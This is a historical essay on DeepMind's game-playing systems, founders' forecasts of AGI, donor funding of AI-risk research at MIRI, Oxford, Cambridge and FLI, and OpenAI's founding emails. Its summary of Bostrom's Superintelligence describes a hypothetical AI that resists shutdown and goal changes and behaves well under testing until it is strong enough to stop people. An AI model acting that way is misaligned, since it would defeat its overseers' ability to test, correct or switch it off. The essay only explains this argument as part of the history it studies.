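Here r is the reward the program had just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the value of the best move available there. The discount γ is a number below 1. A reward gradually raises the value the network gives to moves made long before it. If a shot scores a point, the network learns to give a high value to firing at that moment, then to the move that brought the gun into position, then to the move before that.

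Learning from stored experiences is called experience replay, and it resembles the replay in the sleeping brain that Hassabis had suggested copying in 2010. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called it "neurobiologically inspired" in *From Pixels to Actions*, a company article on the later version of the system. They compared it to activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and reported that the program did far worse without it. But in 2013 Mnih and colleagues had credited the technique to a 1993 report on robot learning and justified it on statistical grounds. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order gets a badly skewed sample. Research on the brain may have helped DeepMind choose a method that engineers already had.

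### How good the Atari player was

Mnih and colleagues tested the program on seven games and compared it with an expert human player, who had played each game for about two hours. They said it beat the expert on three. The table gives the program's average scores. The last column converts them to a scale that DeepMind adopted in 2015, where random play is 0% and the human player is 100%.

| Game | Random play | Program | Human expert | Program on the 0–100% scale |
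|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program was superb at games that reward quick reactions and poor at the last three, which need long-term strategy, as the team acknowledged. The team also described its play on Beam Rider as "close to human performance", which overstates a score of 53%. The paper was otherwise modest, presenting a new way to combine deep learning with reinforcement learning and making no claim about general intelligence. *Google's Intelligence Designer* later reported that Google bought DeepMind shortly after it had shown software that could teach itself classic video games "to a super-human level". The article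 didn't mention the games at which a person was still many times better.

In February 2015 DeepMind published a larger test in *Nature*, in which the program played 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that it did better than earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level on more than half. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind.

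The paper's title included the phrase "human-level control". "Human-level" was the respectable alternative to "AGI", and here it referred to video game scores. The team claimed performance comparable to a professional tester's across the set of games. In the company's own article, Kumaran and Hassabis went further, calling the work "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of challenging tasks. They invited readers to imagine asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

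Some of the press went further. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, wrote in *Nature*'s own news pages that in more than half of the games the computer "became skilled enough to beat a professional human player". The threshold was 75% of the human score, so a program could pass it and still score lower than the human. Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games* better conveyed how laborious this kind of learning is, with the example of an earlier program that had needed 200,000 games against itself before it could beat human experts at backgammon.

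DeepMind's Atari system used the same design and settings for every game, which was a real advance on programs that relied on hand-written descriptions of what to look for. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong, and nothing it had learned about bats and balls helped the next network learn faster. By the test that Legg had set in 2011, the system could now learn many games from the screen but could not yet transfer understanding from one to another.

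Even learning each game separately took longer than the headlines implied. DeepMind (2020) reported that deep reinforcement learning programs had kept failing at four Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore a lot before scoring well. Its program Agent57 was the first to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, eight years after DeepMind began work on the problem.

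### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 turns. That gives roughly 10¹²⁴ possible sequences of moves in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go, so no computer can search more than a tiny part of either. Judging who is winning halfway through a game of Go is also hard, and attempts to write a scoring rule like the one Deep Blue used for chess had failed because of this.

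*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2016) described how DeepMind's program AlphaGo dealt with both problems. The team trained it in three stages.

In the first stage of AlphaGo's training, a 13-layer neural network learned to predict human players' next moves from 30 million positions in games on an internet Go server. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

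In the second stage, a copy of this policy network played against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the team adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The third stage produced a separate "value network", which estimated who would win from a given position. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results and did badly on new positions. They fixed this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and training the network on one position from each.

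During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search of possible continuations. The search favoured moves that had turned out well so far, and gave each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gave to the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. The search therefore tried promising moves first, but their bonus shrank each time, which left room for others. At the end of each line of moves, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game to its end. When the search was over, it played the move that it had explored most often.

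AlphaGo's search used the network that imitated people because it worked better there than the stronger network that had learned from self-play. The team guessed that this was because people consider a wider variety of good moves. AlphaGo therefore still depended during matches on what it had learned from human games.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, it played Fan Hui, the European champion, privately in London and beat him 5–0. Fan was a second-dan professional, and the highest rank is ninth dan. In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a ninth-dan professional with 18 world titles, in Seoul. Lee had said he was confident of winning, but he lost 4–1, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*, winning only the fourth game. By then DeepMind had a much stronger version, which could give the version described in the paper a head start of three or four stones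 and still win more than half the time.

AlphaGo also shows what DeepMind got from the sale. The version that played Fan ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) said in *AlphaGo*, a company article, that the team had used Google's cloud computing extensively. Two of the paper's authors worked for Google in California, including Sutskever of the ImageNet team. Google's computers only partly explain AlphaGo's success, because a version on a single machine, with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors, had won all but one of its games against other programs. But a start-up that had to raise money for each experiment would have found the training much harder to afford.

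### What AlphaGo showed about generality

Silver and colleagues ended their AlphaGo paper with the "hope that human-level performance can now be achieved" in other AI problems that had seemed intractable. Silver and Hassabis told the public that AlphaGo's most significant feature was its use of general machine learning techniques instead of hand-written rules. Because the methods were general, they hoped "one day" to extend them to problems such as climate modelling and disease analysis. They also described AlphaGo's tree search in human terms, writing that it played out games "in its imagination".

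The claim in both texts was about the methods, not whether AlphaGo itself was close to AGI. Later results partly supported that claim. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, and then AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

But the program that beat Lee could only play Go. In some ways it was less general than the Atari system, since it was trained on millions of positions from human games and used some features of the board that people had chosen. It also needed a perfect simulator to look ahead, which was possible because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from every move and both players can see the whole board. A doctor choosing a treatment cannot predict its effects exactly or see everything that matters about the patient's condition. AlphaGo was therefore still far from being able to analyze disease,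 and its win gave no way to estimate how much more research that would take.

The speed of this progress impressed many people. Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had believed a win over a professional at Go to be "at least a decade away", and the company repeated this. Anyone who accepted the claim might reasonably wonder which other forecasts were ten years too long. The evidence was weaker than the claim suggested. The paper cited three sources, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. If the forecasts in the first two were for a wait of about ten years, that time had passed before Fan played. Only the 2014 source, an article in *Wired*, could have contained a forecast that the win beat by a decade.

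The press covered AlphaGo far more than it covered such caveats. A later search of news databases found 1,842 stories that mentioned DeepMind in 2016, more than in 2019. A documentary film about AlphaGo followed. Far more people could understand a contest between a champion and a machine than a table of Atari scores, and they could follow the contest without knowing what the machine was unable to do.

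### How soon DeepMind said AGI would come

DeepMind did not use this attention to promise AGI soon. In the two company articles he helped write, from February 2015 and January 2016, Hassabis gave no date more specific than "one day".

Suleyman made the clearest public forecast of any founder in this period. On 5 December 2016, nine months after the match in Seoul, he told the Disrupt London conference that general AI was still at least a couple of decades away. The headline of Android Authority's report, *DeepMind CEO* (2016), mistakenly gave him Hassabis's job, so some readers probably took the forecast as the CEO's view.

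Suleyman forecast that AGI would arrive no earlier than about 2036. Legg had long forecast an even chance that it would arrive by about 2028. The two men may simply have disagreed, but the date DeepMind gave a general audience at the height of its fame was later than the one its chief scientist had given people who already followed the subject.

Hassabis has since described a faster plan. About 15 years after DeepMind's founding, an interviewer suggested to him that it had been "like a 20-year mission", and he replied that it was "pretty much dead on track", according to Wired's *Demis Hassabis on the future of work in the age of AI*. Twenty years from 2010 is 2030, close to Legg's date. But Hassabis then put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at perhaps 50%, which is less definite than "dead on track". He was also looking back from a time when talk of imminent AGI had become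 normal. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, had already reported him saying that human-level AI might be only a few years off. It would be a mistake to assume the same confidence in 2016, when the company was telling the public that AGI was decades away.

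## How did donors bring AGI into academic debate?

Some of the investors who funded DeepMind's work on AGI also belonged to a smaller group of donors who funded work on its risks. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn both invested in DeepMind and gave to the Singularity Institute, the charity that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Tallinn then helped to found two of the organisations that drew university researchers into the subject.

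### The Singularity Institute's main backers

The Singularity Institute did little academic research in its first decade. Open Philanthropy, which later reviewed the institute's record, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who had backed Vicarious. Its staff understood that for several years the institute had mostly written about AI risk for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematical research on AI safety.

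According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, Thiel put up $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations, and provided half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* lists gifts from his foundation totaling $1,627,000, less than the roughly $2.25 million he reportedly put into DeepMind's first round. Tallinn's total was $1,631,447 in April 2026, but only $1,085,447 in a version of the list from about 2024, so he had given at most that much by 2016.

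MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, so all of Thiel's gifts would have covered about one year of spending at that level. The gifts paid for very little academic work. But Hassabis reached Thiel through MIRI's summit, and MIRI's donors in those years may have helped the people building AGI more than those studying its risks.

### Centres at Oxford and Cambridge

The first large donor to pay for academic work on AGI did not give the money for that purpose. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a small part of the gift funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At first FHI worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, but it also studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or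 of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) work on AI grew out of its work on existential risks. Bostrom started a book on those risks in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011. Hassabis spoke there, two months after DeepMind's official founding, and the organisers circulated an early draft of Bostrom's book. In December 2012 FHI hosted the AGI community's annual conference. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at another Oxford meeting in September 2013. These meetings let people who had met with eye-rolling at mainstream conferences discuss AGI at a famous university.

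Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, lists its funding in a history that he warns is not unbiased. The Oxford Martin School provided £2.5 million in two rounds up to 2014. The insurer Amlin gave £0.9 million for a project on the models that insurers use for catastrophes, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. Most of this money was not for AI in particular, so the researchers chose the subject. Sandberg remembers early years when money was short and staff took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. When a donor let them pick their own questions, they did not have to convince an ordinary research funder that AGI was a sensible thing to study.

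Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. According to the centre's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), Tallinn and Price started talking about global catastrophes in the back of a taxi in Copenhagen, then joined forces with Rees, who had written a book about the dangers of the coming century. Tallinn's first gift was about $200,000. Nine months later, the centre's acting manager explained in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* that this money would pay for lectures, workshops and staff time spent applying for bigger grants. By then Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined the advisory board, though CSER did not yet have a research team. It probably needed famous supporters, since academic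 funders prefer subjects that already have prestige, as Sandberg says of FHI's beginnings.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. By "superintelligence" he meant an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in virtually every field. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain is not the limit of what is possible. Computers have faster components and can copy software exactly, so machines that matched people would probably go on to surpass them.
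2. A machine that was good at AI research could improve its own design, and each improvement could help it make the next. If this took only days or months, one system might become more powerful than everyone else before anyone could respond.
3. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. Almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. In his best-known example, a machine wants only to make as many paperclips as it can.
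4. Very different goals would give a machine the same reasons to resist people. Whatever it wants, it is more likely to get it if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires resources.
5. Tests might not reveal the danger, because a weak system with bad goals could gain by behaving well until it was strong enough to stop. People therefore need to solve the problem of control before they build the first superintelligence.

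Much of the urgency comes from the second step, because if machines improved gradually over decades, with many rival systems at a similar level, people would have time to notice and correct faults. The third and fourth steps also assume a machine that pursues a goal single-mindedly, and in 2014 nobody knew whether a very capable AI would have to do so.

Bostrom claimed much less about timing. He wrote in his preface that his argument did not depend on a big breakthrough being close, though he thought it somewhat likely that superintelligence would arrive this century. A reader could accept all five steps without expecting superintelligence in their lifetime.

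Bostrom's book became a bestseller. Ough reports that it was praised by Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sandberg says FHI's income rose substantially afterwards. Bostrom had worked on the book for about five years, and most of the donors who cared specifically about AI appeared only after he had made his case.

### The warnings of 2014

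Better-known people had written about the subject in newspapers before the book came out. On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* published an article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark of MIT and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate. They used the new science fiction film *Transcendence* to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever.

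They argued that such machines are possible because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged in ways that compute better than a human brain does. They did not forecast when this would happen, but they compared the situation to receiving a message from a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, which suggests a time scale. Only Russell worked in AI. The other three were famous as physicists, which lent weight to the warning but gave them no special knowledge of how fast AI was advancing.

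The four also complained that hardly anyone studied the problem outside a few small non-profit institutes, and named FHI, CSER, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tegmark and Tallinn had just founded FLI with three others, all volunteers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Future of Life Institute*, Wilczek and Tallinn sat on the panel at FLI's opening event at MIT that year. Hawking advised CSER. The article appears to have been sincere, but it also advertised organisations to which three of the four had ties.

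Musk was blunter. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared work on AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase that socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) repeated when reporting his donation to FLI. In November he wrote in a comment on the website Edge.org, which soon disappeared, that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He specified that he did not mean narrow AI, and said that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was progressing.

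Musk's warning put the danger between 2019 and 2024, far sooner than Bostrom or the four scientists had suggested. His comment carried some weight because he had seen DeepMind from the inside as an investor. But DeepMind's published work at the time was on Atari games, and Suleyman, who knew the company better, still put general AI decades away in 2016. Nothing like what Musk described had happened by the end of 2019.

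### A private conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", to bring AI researchers together with people worried about AI. Tallinn helped to pay for it, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so scientists who feared ridicule for discussing AGI could do so without being quoted. A commenter on *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the organisers did not announce the meeting until it was over.

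Four of the scientific committee's eleven members worked for Google: DeepMind's three founders and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The committee also included Russell, Tegmark, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008–09. Nearly 80 people appear in the group photograph, including professors of AI, economists, lawyers, Musk, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Ilya Sutskever, the novelist Vernor Vinge, and Howie Lempel, who helped Open Philanthropy decide which work on catastrophic risks to fund. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known deep learning researchers, do not appear in it.

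AGI took up about half the programme. Two sessions dealt with economics and law. A third asked how and when people might create human-level AI, and its speakers were Hassabis, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. Hassabis and George ran companies that were trying to build it. *The Future of AI*, the Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies for the meeting, lists Hassabis as the leader of "Google's general AI efforts". The fourth session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The institute later posted slides from most of the speakers but none from Hassabis or Musk, so there is no public record of what dates, if any, either man gave.

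### What the signatories agreed to

On 11 January the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter with more than 70 signatures, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AAAI's magazine printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and FLI eventually counted 11,251. The signatories were not all AI researchers, but they included many leading ones. The list in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* includes Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Norvig and Horvitz, as well as the president of AAAI and all three DeepMind founders.

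Signing the letter did not commit any of them to the view that AGI was near. The letter contains neither "AGI" nor "human-level AI". Its only statement about speed is that, by broad consensus, AI research "is progressing steadily". Horvitz and Selman had also used the word "steadily" in 2009. The letter mentions successes in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving cars, which are all narrow AI. It says that AI's effect on society is likely to grow, and it recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but does not name any.

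Someone who thought AGI impossible could have signed this document without contradicting themselves. Its wording allowed people with very different views to sign, including Yudkowsky, the far more optimistic Goertzel, and Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the sceptical AAAI panel.

The letter came with a longer document on research priorities, which did discuss machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It argued that some extra research was worth doing now if there was a non-negligible chance of building such machines in the foreseeable future. A reader could accept that argument without thinking they were likely, and signing the letter did not imply agreement with everything in the document.

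On the day the carefully worded letter was published, Galef (2015) wrote on FLI's website, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, that the signatories saw "rapid progress in AI". The letter does not use the word "rapid" or suggest that progress was rapid.

### Musk's $10 million

Four days later Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his explanation that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and he agreed with them. This can't be his only reason, since he had been warning about AI for months and had just spoken at the conference. But the letter gave him stronger support to cite than his own fears. The press still emphasized those fears. The headline of the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* doesn't match the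 article, in which Tegmark explains that FLI chose its name to "emphasize the positive".

FLI invited proposals almost at once. Applicants had until 1 March to submit 300 to 1,000 words, according to the call that Hibbard (2015) forwarded to a mailing list in *Request for proposals*. The Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main computing society, reported that most grants would be between $100,000 and $500,000. The research had to aim at making AI robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI would give priority to work that would still apply if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", a preference the open letter had not included.

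Nearly 300 applicants replied. On 1 July the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes their projects, which were varied. The last column of this selection indicates whether a project would still be worth doing if AGI never came.

| Who led it | What the project was to do | Useful without AGI? |
|---|---|---|
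| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Build toy models of the problem of aligning very powerful AI with human interests | Hardly |
| Seth Baum | Map the steps by which people might build superintelligence, and the risks at each | No |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Set up a centre on AI strategy and policy | Partly |
| Owain Evans | Learn what people want from their choices, allowing for mistakes and procrastination | Yes |
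| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Make systems act cautiously when they meet something their designers never foresaw | Yes |
| Stefano Ermon | Give guarantees about the reasoning of systems such as self-driving cars | Yes |
| Peter Asaro | Work out who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm | Yes |
| Heather Roff | Study how people can keep meaningful control of weapons | Yes |

Most of the projects did not depend on AGI, but the largest grant went to Bostrom's centre, whose researchers focused almost entirely on it. The centre received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on "smarter-than-human" AI.

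Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. In return it got a close look at the process, since its adviser Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round. Ten advanced, but his support did not guarantee them funding. Four won grants, and the panel rejected at least four others.

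The competition also had faults, which Open Philanthropy listed in its account of the grant. FLI greatly overestimated how many first-round proposals were excellent. Organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew, perhaps because the money was no longer worth the effort. Few of the projects were in deep learning, the part of AI that was advancing fastest.

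### Open Philanthropy's own grants

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority and began to choose its own grantees. It did not need to believe that AGI was close, because a one-in-ten chance is enough for a donor who thinks the stakes are enormous. In 2015 its staff had written only that machines might plausibly match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century". In May 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, estimated at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution.

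The largest grant was $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell, with Selman among his collaborators. Open Philanthropy explained that no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority seemed as concerned with these risks, and that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within AI. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he would not have announced a centre without a much larger sum.

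MIRI, which had worked on the problem for far longer, got $500,000. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy had its own advisers assess five of MIRI's best recent results and sent four of them to outside academics, mostly computer science professors. The reviewers found most of the work technically demanding but unimpressive. The advisers judged that the work as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also thought it especially unlikely to help if someone built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, was among the more favourable.

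Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year. It still gave a smaller sum, partly because its judgment of the research might be wrong and partly because MIRI had explained early and in detail why a machine's goals might not match its makers'. But it believed that MIRI's manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case colleagues associated them with MIRI. If so, some of Thiel and Tallinn's earlier donations hindered the academic acceptance that later donors wanted.

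### Two readings of the money

Considerable evidence supports the view that rich men bought attention for a speculative idea. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down*, a news report on FHI's closure in 2024, credits the institute and Bostrom with having "taught the world to fear" existential risks from AI. Open Philanthropy counted an increase in the "perceived legitimacy" of AI safety research among the benefits of the FLI grants, so it hoped the money would help make the field respectable. The people involved also knew one another well. At least nine of the grant winners had been in the photograph in Puerto Rico. Daniel Dewey, who was a fellow at FHI when the year began, helped FLI run the competition in which FHI did best, and later joined Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the 37 grants went to members of effective altruism,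 a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and that these recipients would quite likely have done similar work anyway.

The order of events in January 2015 also fits this view. Researchers signed a letter about robust AI and steady progress. Musk cited their agreement when he donated, and FLI then favoured proposals about AI far more advanced than any that existed. A signatory who cared only about self-driving cars had therefore unintentionally helped raise money for the study of superintelligence.

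The alternative explanation is that donors paid for questions that other funders had neglected, and left academics to judge the answers. The grants support this explanation better than the publicity does. FLI turned down most of its applicants. Dietterich's problem, how a machine can behave sensibly when it meets something nobody anticipated, matters for any AI that works outside a laboratory. Open Philanthropy published an unflattering review of MIRI even though it largely shared MIRI's concerns, which is hard to reconcile with a donor simply wanting AGI fears to look respectable. The grants were also too small to sway many researchers. Many of the FLI projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy said it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

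The publicity probably fits the first view, and most of the research probably fits the second. Under either view, the donors didn't need anyone to believe that AGI was near. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* includes a summary of AI Impacts, a funded project that studied when AI might match people. According to that summary, many experts expected this to happen "within a century".

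The money's effect on academics' research is harder to judge. By 2017 FLI was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants, but Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were applying the label "AI safety" to work they would have done anyway. If that was common, the grants changed the researchers' vocabulary more than their interests. The new vocabulary did reach the US National Science Foundation. An official there contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to put similar language into a call for proposals. The call was for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves, which scientists could take up without having any opinion about AGI.

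## What did OpenAI's founders say about AGI, in public and in private?

On 25 May 2015, four months after Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research, Sam Altman emailed him about building AI. Altman had been considering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that his firm, Y Combinator, might start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that evening that this was "Probably worth a conversation", according to the court document reprinted in TechEmails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

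The conversation led to OpenAI, which the two men announced on 11 December 2015. That June, Altman had told Musk that the lab's mission would be to "create the first general AI". The public announcement contains neither "general AI" nor "AGI".

### How the emails became public

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a competing company, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the lab's first chief technology officer, accusing them of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) and the broadcaster DW.

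*Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by three o'clock each day. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the exhibits released up to 1 May. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the full text of many of the emails, along with others that OpenAI published in 2024 to answer Musk's accusations.

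Lawyers for the two sides chose these emails to win an argument about a charity's duties. They had little reason to look for messages about when AGI might arrive, so the small number of such messages proves nothing. They also quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote that in 2017 he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* prints more of the notes from the 2017 call, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also some kind of company.

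OpenAI also chose evidence that suited it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes an email of 20 November 2015 in which Musk thought it "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). In another email that month, which became a trial exhibit, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity with no company alongside it. Reading only one of these emails would give the wrong idea of what he wanted.

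The founders' private statements were not necessarily more honest than their public ones. When Altman described his plan to Musk, he was trying to win over a very rich man who was widely known to fear AI.

### Altman's plan and the meeting at SpaceX

Altman set out the plan to Musk on 24 June 2015. The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, build the first general AI, and use it for "individual empowerment". Spreading the technology widely seemed safest to Altman, and he thought safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. If it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

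Altman assumed that general AI was possible but did not say when it would come. His argument from May did not depend on a date, because if somebody is bound to build a dangerous machine eventually, it matters who does it first, whether that happens in ten years or fifty. But he proposed to start hiring at once and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in about three years. This suggests he did not expect general AI to take a century.

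Musk had already agreed to help start a rival lab when the DeepMind group came to SpaceX that August for the safety board's meeting. Altman had proposed the lab in May, and Musk had accepted the outline in writing in June. The meeting may have made Musk more determined, but The Verge lists no founding email between June and October, so the exhibits don't show whether it did.

Musk gave a more personal explanation when he testified in court, tracing the whole story of OpenAI to Larry Page calling him a "specieist" for worrying about AI replacing people (Fortune, 2026). Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind himself in 2014 shows that he already distrusted Google's plans. The insult may explain why he said yes to Altman, but Altman made the proposal, and he also wanted someone to build AGI before Google did.

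### Money, control and "strong AI"

By October Altman and Musk were discussing money. According to The Verge's summary, Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million, then asked for an additional $30 million over five years. OpenAI has since said that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million in total, so Altman may have asked Musk for only the $30 million. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week". He did not expect anything from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own AI lab at Facebook.

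Altman also proposed a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical, because he didn't want to pay for something that "goes in what turns out to be the wrong direction". On 20 November, Altman told him that the lab's bylaws would require the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI attached its bylaws to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with the state of California. Their table of contents has no heading for dangerous technology.

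Musk described the aim in November as "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity". Strong AI was Kurzweil's preferred term for AGI. Musk wanted to call the lab Freemind to convey the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He expected his involvement to shock people but thought he had to admit to it. If he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, then "action should follow belief".

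These emails contain the strongest claims any founder made in 2015. Musk treated strong AI as possible, called the threat from it near-term, and thought it might be the biggest threat facing humanity. When Altman suggested a name connected with Alan Turing, Musk liked the idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that "sounds too much like we are replacing humans".

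### Writing the announcement

Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the announcement on 22 November. He thought it most important to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and said he was comfortable with a stronger message if that felt right. Musk wanted something aimed more at the general public, with a longer version for recruits. By 8 December, Musk too was putting recruitment first. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman, adding that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that".

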